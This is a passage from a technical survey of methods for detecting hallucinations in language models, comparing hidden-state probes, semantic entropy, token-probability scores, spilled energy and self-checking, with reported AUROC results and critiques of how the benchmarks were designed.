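These six figures average 0.857, lower than the 0.894 for all responses together. Pooling the responses makes the task easier because a probe can do better by scoring Mistral's responses higher than GPT-4's, without identifying which of Mistral's responses are wrong.

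The six models that wrote the test text also wrote text in the training data. To estimate performance on text from a new model, Rathmayr and colleagues removed one model's text at a time from the training data, along with every prompt used in the test. This changed the AUROC by an average of −0.003, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual models. The probe therefore doesn't depend much on being trained on text from the model it is tested on. But all six models date from 2023, and newer ones may make subtler errors.

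Changing the dataset mattered more. Without further training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 for answers to questions in HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of a response was unsupported. The observers' answers had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73, each at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same observer. They conclude that the hidden states contain information that is missing from the observer's answer. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on thousands of labelled responses, while the observers received one untested prompt and no examples.

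### What the observer detects

An observer has no access to the writer's logits or hidden states, so its signal can't directly measure the writer's uncertainty. Suppose the writer assigns 99% probability to a paracetamol limit of 4 grams, but the leaflet gives 3 grams. The observer can still flag the answer. If an uncertain writer happens to choose "3", the answer matches the leaflet and the observer has no reason to flag it. The most natural explanation is that the observer's hidden states reflect a mismatch between the answer and the document.

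The probe could also respond to features of the response that often accompany errors, such as length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.66 in *Grounding Probes*, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. A more direct test would keep the response fixed and edit the document. If the leaflet's limit changes from 3 grams to 4, the answer "4 grams" becomes supported, and the probe's score for it should fall. The observer may also have learned the usual limit, so this test would show whether that knowledge raises the score of a faithful answer.

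An observer's success also affects how to interpret probes on the writer. The writer reads the document and its own earlier words, so its hidden states can reflect the same mismatch that an observer detects. Detecting a contextual hallucination from those states therefore isn't enough to show that the writer was uncertain or "knew" it was departing from the document. Researchers would need to show that the writer's hidden states predict the error better than an equally capable observer's do on the same responses. Rathmayr and colleagues did not make this comparison, and for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 they couldn't, because OpenAI doesn't release those models' hidden states.

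## Detecting hallucinations from token probabilities and repeated answers

When a question comes without a document, a detector has no text to check the answer against. Many detectors instead measure how uncertain the model is, on the theory that a model will spread its probability over several answers if it hasn't learned the fact.

### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest scores use probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. A detector can take the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, the lowest probability of any token, or the entropy of the choice at one position:

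$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. If a model divides its probability equally among the 31 possible days of the month for a birthday, the entropy is ln 31, or about 3.4. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) proposed measuring entropy at the first token the model generates, where it should be higher for hallucinated answers.

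The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. Taking the mean over tokens corrects for length. Farquhar and colleagues note that this has worked fairly well in practice but has little theoretical justification.

All these scores mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. Here are two invented answers.

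| Answer | Token probabilities | Mean log-probability | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Born on 3 July" (wrong) | 0.30, 0.95, 0.05, 0.20 | −1.47 | 0.05 |
| "That would be Paris" (right) | 0.04, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 | −0.85 | 0.04 |

The right answer looks slightly more suspicious when judged by its lowest token probability, only because "That" is an unusual first word. The mean ranks the two answers correctly, but extra predictable words can inflate it. If the model had written "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on 3 July", the words before the date would have raised the mean without making the date any more certain.

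### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by comparing what several answers mean. The model answers the same question repeatedly, usually ten times, and a second model groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would form one group. The entropy is then calculated over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

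In the simplest version, $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose that of ten answers about the capital of Toledo District, six mean Punta Gorda, three mean Belmopan and one means Corozal. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. The score is calculated for the question rather than for any one answer, so it would be 0.90 whether the user saw "Punta Gorda" or "Corozal".

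In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old. They used 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, Google searches, Wikipedia, biomedicine and school mathematics, and gave the models no supporting passages. For each question, they graded one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and calculated the entropy from ten more answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

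Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, scored 0.691, and a probe on the final hidden state scored 0.687. The test counted every kind of error, including wrong answers that the model gives consistently, which semantic entropy can't detect.

The grouping can also go wrong. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

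A paragraph makes many claims, and repeated attempts may cover different ones, so Farquhar and colleagues checked claims individually. They extracted 150 claims from biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4 and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the questions for each claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

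The main drawback is the extra computation. The model has to generate ten extra answers, and grouping them requires checking whether one answer implies another, 18 times if all ten agree and up to 90 times if all ten differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state

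Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. They labeled each training question by the semantic entropy of ten answers to it, so they didn't need to know which answers were right. After training, the probe doesn't need repeated answers. It uses one hidden state, either from the end of the answer or from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

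The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the best results, for Llama-2-7B on the biomedical dataset, are explained by the dataset's many yes/no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising that type of question.

Kossen and colleagues found better evidence that the probes track uncertainty by giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had never been trained on questions with passages.

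These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when both were tested on datasets included in their training. On a dataset left out of training, their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas a probe trained on correctness may learn clues specific to its dataset. The probes still did worse than semantic entropy calculated from ten answers.

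### Asking the model to check its own answer

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) also compares repeated answers, but scores each sentence of a longer response by whether the other responses agree with it. If one biography gives a birthplace that the others contradict, that sentence gets a high inconsistency score. The method needs only text, so it works on closed models. It did better than the other detectors in its tests, but the tests used only 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about individual people. The best variant prompts a language model to compare each sentence with each of the other responses, which takes 80 comparisons for an eight-sentence biography and ten other responses.

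A more direct approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic researchers had models propose an answer, then measured P(True), the probability they assigned to the response "True". Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were suitably formatted. P(True) also gave encouraging results on open-ended answers, and improved when the prompt included several of the model's own sampled answers.

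Later results for P(True) are less encouraging. When Farquhar and colleagues gave each model its sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698. In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026), it averaged only 0.51 across nine datasets for the chat version of Llama 3 8B and 0.56 for the chat version of Mistral 7B. The two studies used different datasets, and the samples and graded examples may have raised the score in the earlier one. A model can also repeat its mistake when it judges its own answer, as when Gemma gave a 94% probability that BMW was a correct answer to the question about the Volvo bus.

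Methods that use repeated answers have also performed poorly with newer chat models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and P(True), among other methods, were close to chance on RAGTruth. However, RAGTruth's labels are for responses that older models wrote, and a newer model's uncertainty needn't match those models' mistakes.

### Spilled energy

Minut and colleagues propose a score that compares raw logits from two successive steps, without any training or repeated answers:

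$$\Delta E = z(x) - \ln \sum_k e^{z'_k}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the logit of the token the model chose, and the $z'_k$ are the logits of all possible tokens at the next step. The difference is called *spilled energy* because machine-learning researchers sometimes treat negative logits as energies. Wrong answers should have higher spilled energy.

The argument that spilled energy should be zero starts from the rule for conditional probability, $p(B \mid A) = p(A, B) / p(A)$. Softmax is also a fraction. If its numerator represents "A followed by B", its denominator, the sum over all tokens, must represent A alone. But the model already computed a score for A one step earlier, when it generated A. These two scores for A should cancel when we multiply the probabilities along a sentence, and spilled energy measures how far they are from cancelling.

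Suppose the model chooses a token with a logit of 2.4, and at the next step the only three possible tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Since ln(e² + e¹ + e⁰) is about 2.4, the spilled energy is about zero. If the three logits were −3, −4 and −5 instead, the spilled energy would be about 5, but the next-token probabilities would be the same.

A language model can therefore predict text perfectly and still have large spilled energy. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the architecture or training objective forces the two scores to match, though they argue that correct language modelling implies a match. The blog post *What does a language model model?* also disagrees with their interpretation. The case for using spilled energy as a detector thus rests on experiments.

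In one experiment, the researchers added random errors to sums of 13-digit numbers. Spilled energy reliably separated correct totals from wrong ones, even when the error was at most 10. The models did not make these errors themselves, so the nine standard datasets are a better guide to ordinary errors. The table shows AUROCs for two chat models on some of those datasets.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
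|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Math | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| IMDB (judging film reviews) | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| **Average of all nine** | **0.73** | **0.77** |

Spilled energy needs no training data, so Minut and colleagues compared it with probes trained on one dataset and tested on all nine. The probes averaged 0.64 for Llama and 0.66 for Mistral. This supports using spilled energy when no labelled data from the same task exist, at least for factual questions. When the Llama probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, it beat spilled energy on five of the nine, including IMDB, where it scored 0.96 against 0.48.

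The comparison with ordinary logits is less convincing. For answers with several tokens, the main results used the lowest spilled energy among the tokens but the highest logit score. The paper's appendix also reports results using the lowest logit score for the base version of Llama 3. This raises the logit score's average AUROC from 0.57 to 0.73, above the 0.69 for spilled energy. Some of spilled energy's reported advantage may therefore come from how the researchers combined the token scores.

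Spilled energy also depends on finding the words that contain the answer, because punctuation and the first words of sentences often cause false alarms. For open-ended questions, another language model had to extract the answer. It succeeded on 87% to 94% of responses, and the researchers dropped the rest. Long answers with many claims would be harder to handle this way.

### What each method needs

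The table compares the methods for one short answer that the model has already written.

| Method | Extra answers or runs | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | none | probabilities of the chosen tokens |
| Entropy at one token | none | probabilities of all tokens |
| Spilled energy | one run of another model to find the answer | all logits |
| Semantic entropy probe | none after training | hidden states |
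| P(True) | one, or eleven if the model first sees ten samples | probability of "True" |
| Semantic entropy | ten, plus comparisons of meaning | text only |
| SelfCheckGPT | about ten, plus comparisons for each sentence | text only |

Users of closed models can therefore often use only the methods that require the most computation. With an open-weight model, a detector can add almost no computation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's small classifier, which uses log-probability statistics such as the mean and the minimum, added about 2 milliseconds per answer.

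### When the model is confidently wrong

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model gave the correct answer ten times. SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction, and the token probabilities may be high. A popular misconception in the training text could cause the repeated error, but the error can also occur when the model has given the right answer under another prompt.

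In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give a wrong answer with high certainty despite knowing the right one. They repeated the earlier test for such errors with two different introductions to the questions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student named Bob only needs to pass a test, and the prompt says that guessing is better than not answering. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

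Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the confident side of the threshold. The model knew the right answer to all the questions it got wrong here, and such errors were a minority in the earlier tests of what models know. The study excluded questions on which the model had learned something false, so it doesn't show how common confident errors are overall.

Fine-tuning made Mistral more confident in its errors. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

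These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Mistral's chat version on TriviaQA, the sets of questions with confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 36%, on the measure that Cavus and colleagues used for sets of neurons, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors but also flag more correct answers, since models gave many correct answers with low certainty.

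*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect errors that semantic entropy misses by grouping answers by meaning and scoring the groups with raw logits. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 2 and 0. The paper reports significantly better detection on several benchmarks. When a model always repeats the same false answer, such a score can help only if the logits tend to be lower than for a correct answer given just as consistently.

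## Training a probe to detect hallucinations from hidden states

Uncertainty scores fail when a model is confident in a false answer. A probe may catch some of these errors, even ones the model would repeat every time, because it learns which patterns in the hidden states tend to accompany errors. It needs labelled answers to learn from and access to the hidden states.

### From labelled answers to a probe

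Suppose a researcher wants a probe that flags false birthdays in the answers of one chat model. The work goes in this order:

1. Have the model answer several thousand questions in its own words, with the prompts and decoding settings that users will have.
2. Label each claim in the answers as true or false.
3. Divide the questions into three groups, for training, tuning and testing. All answers to one question belong in the same group, so that the probe can't succeed by remembering the question.
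4. Choose a few candidate tokens and layers, and save the hidden state at each.
5. Fit a regularised logistic regression to the training group for every candidate.
6. Use the tuning group to pick the token, the layer, the strength of the regularisation and the threshold for a warning.
7. Run the finished probe on the test group once.

The first step produces *live-generated responses*. Many studies instead feed the model responses that someone else wrote, called *teacher-forced responses*. These take less work because datasets supply the labels, but the model might never have written them. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on responses that people had edited to contain false details. These probes generalised poorly to the model's own hallucinations.

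For a hidden state $h$, logistic regression estimates the probability that the claim is false as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. The first part penalises confident mistakes, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty matters because a hidden state often has about 4,000 numbers. With fewer training examples than that, a probe without a penalty can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

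Tuning choices, such as which layer to probe, should be made on data separate from the test set. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) used 10,000 trivia questions for training, 1,000 for choosing the layer and 17,944 for testing. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) had only about 80 test examples per dataset and seems to have reported the layer with the best test score out of about 30. Some layers will do well on 80 examples by luck, so picking the best one makes the result look too good.

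### A probe with two numbers

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (1, 0) for true answers and (3, 2) for false ones. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the direction (2, 2), so the probe scores a hidden state $(x, y)$ as $2x + 2y$. The average true answer scores 2 and the average false answer scores 10, so the threshold is the midpoint, 6. A new answer with the hidden state (3, 1) scores 8, so the probe flags it.

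This probe uses only the averages, but logistic regression also accounts for how much the numbers vary. If both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 around their averages, (2, 2) is the best direction. If the first number instead has a standard deviation of 2, for reasons unrelated to truth, it is less reliable, and dividing each weight by its number's variance gives (0.5, 2). The threshold becomes 3 and the new answer scores 3.5, so the probe still flags it. But the estimated chance that the answer is false falls from 88% to 62%, assuming bell-shaped distributions and equal numbers of true and false answers.

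### From supplied statements to live answers

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates true answers from false ones, without using any labels. They wrote out each yes/no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". They then searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 nearly satisfy both conditions, while 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy only the first. This method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When a misleading prompt cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the method's accuracy did not fall.

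Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) became the standard example of a probe trained with labels. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed labelled statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B and trained a small neural network on the hidden states from each of five layers. To check that the network had learned more than the statements' topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

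Both studies gave the models finished statements. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024) instead let four Mistral and Llama models answer freely and labelled the answers. A free answer can run to several sentences, so the researchers had to choose which token's hidden state to probe.

### Reading the answer itself

In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues define the *exact answer tokens* as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring the text that follows. The table shows the AUROC of linear probes on two of the chat models for each choice of token.

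| Token | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The last token of the response can still attend to "Hartford", but by then the model may be describing the city or ending its reply, so it is less likely to carry forward the information that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. Probing the answer itself improved the result by a large margin in three of the columns and by only 0.02 in the other.

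Some of this gain comes from the choice of tokens rather than from hidden states. For Mistral's trivia answers, the AUROC of the lowest logit also rose, from 0.63 to 0.75, when Orgad and colleagues used only the exact answer tokens. Finding those tokens requires an extra step, in which they used a language model to pick them out of each response.

### What a probe can read before the answer

The first row of the table comes from hidden states computed before the model writes anything. A probe on these states can estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular answer is correct. Suppose a model names the capital of Toledo District correctly in four of ten attempts. The hidden state at the end of the question is the same in all ten, so the probe must give the correct and incorrect answers the same score.

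More elaborate training can make such early warnings surprisingly good. Mrykhin and Malykh first trained ordinary linear probes on live answers from three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On trivia, probes that read the hidden state after the answer had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.77. The researchers then inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input, as if they were extra tokens, and trained them together with the probe. The AUROC rose to 0.79 for the smallest model and 0.87 for the largest. A probe trained this way to read the hidden state before the answer beat the ordinary probe reading it afterwards in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

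The extra vectors alter the hidden states of all the tokens after them, so this detector needs a separate run of the model to keep the answer unchanged. Training it on trivia for the 8-billion-parameter model took about 85 minutes on one graphics processor. The longest training run took 27 hours.

### Choosing a layer

The best layer to probe is usually between the middle and the end of the model, possibly because the relevant facts aren't yet available in the early layers and the last few mainly choose the next token. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found the best results at layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 for Mistral-7B and layer 18 for Qwen2.5-7B. Aiersilan found a similar range on three sets of ordinary questions and claims, with peaks at layers 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral and at 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen. For live answers, Mrykhin and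 Malykh found the typical best layer 68% of the way through the smallest Qwen3 model, 69% through the 8-billion-parameter model and 89% through the largest.

The exact layer often matters little. The probes that Lee and colleagues trained had an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. Averaging five probes from the most promising layers gave 0.954 and avoids having to pick a single layer. For some tasks, early layers work nearly as well as later ones. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes for detecting departures from supplied text reached 95% of their best performance by layer 4.

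### How simple the signal is

The 0.952 figure comes from regularised logistic regression on three base models and three datasets. Lee and colleagues compared it with twelve more complicated designs, such as tracking changes from layer to layer, and none did better. A small neural network on the same hidden states came within 0.002 of the regression's score. Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly a *mean shift*, a difference between the average hidden states of true and false answers, like the direction (2, 2) in the two-number example.

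To test this, they measured how well probes did with and without that direction.

| What the probe could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything, without regularisation | 0.928 |
| The mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| That direction and four others | 0.891 |
| Everything except the mean-shift direction | 0.499 |

Logistic regression would give the result in the last row on almost any data, so the result is little evidence that a single direction contains the whole signal. Removing the direction (2, 2) from the two-number example turns both averages, (1, 0) and (3, 2), into (0.5, −0.5). When the averages are equal, logistic regression fits best by giving every number a weight of zero, so its predictions are no better than chance. This would happen even if the remaining numbers separated true from false answers in some more complicated pattern.

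The close match between logistic regression and the neural network is better evidence of a simple signal, because the network could have used such a pattern. The second row also shows that one direction isn't enough for the best performance. Most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 seems to come from allowing for variation unrelated to truth, as the weights (0.5, 2) did. A method that estimates this variation more carefully closed about 73% of the gap.

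The researchers designed most of the twelve alternatives to test one idea at a time. They also ran several published detectors, some outside the conditions they were built for. One was the *ICR Probe* of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), which measures whether each layer's update to the hidden state follows the tokens that the layer attends to. If it doesn't, the MLP sublayer probably contributed most of the update. The ICR Probe scored only 0.578 in this comparison, but it scored 0.73 to 0.84 in its original tests on other models and datasets, where it beat Azaria and Mitchell's network in 10 of 12 cases. Mrykhin and Malykh's trainable vectors also clearly outperformed logistic regression with live answers. So a simple probe is a strong baseline, but it isn't always the best detector.

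### Paired examples and live answers

Lee and colleagues' main results all use *paired examples*, in which a dataset supplies both true and false answers and the model only reads them. The difference in averages between true and false answers might therefore reflect how people or other models write false answers. Length explains little of this difference, since it had an AUROC of at most 0.61 on its own.

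In a small test, the researchers took the mean-shift direction from paired examples in TruthfulQA and applied it to 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, although a probe on the paired examples reached 0.943. The mean-shift direction for the generated answers was nearly perpendicular to the one from the paired examples. A probe trained on generated answers could still work, as Mrykhin and Malykh's did, but 0.952 does not estimate how well a probe would do on a chatbot's own answers.

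Paired examples also put methods that rely on repeated answers at a disadvantage. In Aiersilan's tests, linear probes scored at least 0.90 and no sampling method exceeded 0.55. The sampling methods generated new answers from the prompt and did not use the supplied answer, so they couldn't distinguish a true answer from a false one when both had the same prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show that probes are better than semantic entropy at detecting a model's own errors.

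### Warnings from the question and warnings from the answer

When a model answers "Columbia" to a question about the capital of South Carolina, a probe on its hidden states could respond to how well the answer fits the question, or to something about the answer alone. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (ACL 2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues found both kinds of signal in 12 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions.

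Their main test was *attention knockout*. They stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, here "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe read. They called an example *question-anchored* if this changed the probe's prediction and *answer-anchored* if it didn't.

This rule will sort any set of examples into two groups, so on its own it can't show that two mechanisms exist. Other tests support the distinction:

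- A measure of how strongly the probe's result depended on attention to the question had two separate peaks, one of them near zero.
- Blocking random words of the question had much less effect than blocking the key words.
- In *token patching*, the researchers took correct answers and replaced the subject of the question with one from another question. For instance, "Columbia" might now follow a question about Norway. The verdict changed much more often for question-anchored examples.
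- When the model read the answer without the question, the probe's scores changed considerably for question-anchored examples and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

The last result limits what an answer-anchored warning can mean, because a score that stays the same when the model never sees the question can't come from a failed attempt to recall the fact. The answer "3 July" alone doesn't show that the question was about Kalai's birthday, so a probe could judge it only by general clues, such as which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. But longer answers may repeat the subject, as in "Kalai was born on 3 July", which lets the model check the date against the name even without the question.

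Luo and colleagues also found that models answered question-anchored examples more accurately, and that these examples tended to be about better-known subjects. They infer that models use the question when they know the fact and rely on the answer alone when they don't. The sorting rule could produce part of this pattern. If blocking the question tends to make the probe predict "false", its prediction would change for examples it first judged true, which would then count as question-anchored, but not for those it first judged false. The question-anchored group would contain more correct answers for that reason alone.

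The distinction helps detection. A second probe could predict which group an example belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 for three of the models. The researchers used its prediction to combine two probes, one trained on each group. For Llama 3 8B on PopQA, a dataset with many obscure subjects, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92, while combining two ordinary probes left it at 0.89. Another version, which learned how much to strengthen or weaken attention from the answer to the question, reached 0.94.

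### Flagging errors in long answers

Because a long answer can mix true and false claims, Obeso and colleagues trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They started with the 2,280 prompts in LongFact and wrote about ten times as many new ones, asking about famous people, scientific topics, references and court cases. Claude then searched the web to label each name, date or citation, making errors at the rates described earlier. The researchers trained the main probes on about 25,000 labelled responses from five chat models, including some short trivia answers.

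A label covers a whole phrase, but the error may be in one token, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". If the probe gives four tokens of a false phrase probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, scoring each token separately gives an average loss of 1.58, as if the probe had mostly failed. Scoring only the highest probability gives a loss of 0.11. Training started with the per-token loss and gradually moved to the loss based on the highest probability, so the probe learned to give a high probability to at least one token in a false phrase and to no tokens in a true one.

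The researchers trained two versions of the probe. The linear probe reads a hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers and leaves the model unchanged. The other version adds *adapters*, small sets of trainable weights in the earlier layers that change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
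|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on data from HealthBench or MATH, so the medical results are good evidence that the probes work on new long-form prompts. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because each solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens. Longer solutions therefore had more chances to get a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

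Even an AUROC of 0.90 leaves many false alarms. On LongFact, the probe with adapters caught 72% of hallucinated items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. At those rates, if a model wrote 1,000 names and dates, 100 of them false, the probe would flag 72 false ones and 90 true ones, so fewer than half of its warnings would be correct. These figures also depend on Claude's labels, which are more likely to be wrong for true but obscure facts. If such a fact is labeled as hallucinated, a probe that flags it because it is obscure would be counted as correct.

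Adapters can also change what the model writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the original and modified next-token probabilities. The penalty almost eliminated the differences for Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROC on LongFact was still 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe.

Linear probes trained only on short trivia answers, which are much easier to label than long answers, transferred poorly to long ones. Their AUROC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long answers transferred better, with an AUROC on trivia less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on trivia. Long answers contain many kinds of claims in many contexts, probably including some similar to trivia answers, while each trivia example contains only one answer to one question.

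Scoring names and dates also misses errors in which every item is real but the relationship is wrong, such as "Elton John was born in New York". Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this, although their labels sometimes covered a longer phrase when the error had no single location. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025), Han, Band and colleagues trained probes to score whole claims. They tested open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters and found that probes were competitive with methods based on repeated answers while using up to 100 times less computation. A claim-level probe can assess the relationship between two names, but only after the model has stated it, whereas a token-level probe can raise a warning mid-sentence.

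## Checking what a detector responds to

A probe learns whatever separates false answers from true ones in its training data, and this may have little to do with truth. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on birthdays, taking the true dates from an encyclopedia and having a language model invent the false ones. If the true dates look like "3 July" and the false ones like "July 3rd", the probe can score nearly perfectly by detecting the format. That probe would be useless on a chatbot's answers, which all have the same format.

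### Shortcuts and how to test for them

| What the detector may respond to | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | False answers are longer | Train a simple classifier on the text alone |
| Topic or task | Most of the errors are in medical answers | Score each topic separately, then try an unseen dataset |
| Difficulty | Most of the errors are on hard questions | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
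| A familiar name | Most of the errors are about obscure people | Compare people who are equally well known |

The shortcuts a probe can use depend on how researchers built the dataset. If the dataset pairs a true and a false answer to every question, the topic, difficulty and name are the same for both, but the style may differ. If the tested model writes one answer to each question, the style is more uniform, but a probe can do well by recognising hard questions or obscure names.

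A detector can get a high AUROC by measuring only how difficult a question is. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. Such a detector would have an AUROC of 0.90 across all the questions, but only 0.5, or chance, at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

*DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector that can work from the question's hidden states, before the model has written anything. Using only those states, it beat earlier detectors in most of the paper's tests, although adding the answer's hidden states improved the results. Such an early warning is useful for passing hard questions to a stronger model.

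A text-only baseline should receive the same text as the detector but no hidden states. For example, it could learn from the training answers which words and lengths go with errors. If it scores as well as the detector on new answers, there is no evidence that the hidden states add anything. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple rules based on response length can rival complex detectors.

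### Recognising the task instead of the error

RAGTruth responses come from three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing structured data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) points out that error rates differ greatly between the tasks. In the test set, 82% of Llama-2-7B's data descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of its answers and 34% of its summaries.

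The researchers built a deliberately naive classifier that flags every data description and nothing else. It caught 54% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 12% of the supported ones. For a yes/no detector, those rates give an AUROC of (1 + 0.54 − 0.12)/2, or 0.71. On the same responses, the two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.70.

ReDeEP did much worse when the researchers tested each task separately. The table compares its token-level version with a linear probe at its best layer.

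| Llama-2-7B responses | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Data descriptions | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three tasks together | 0.73 | 0.80 |

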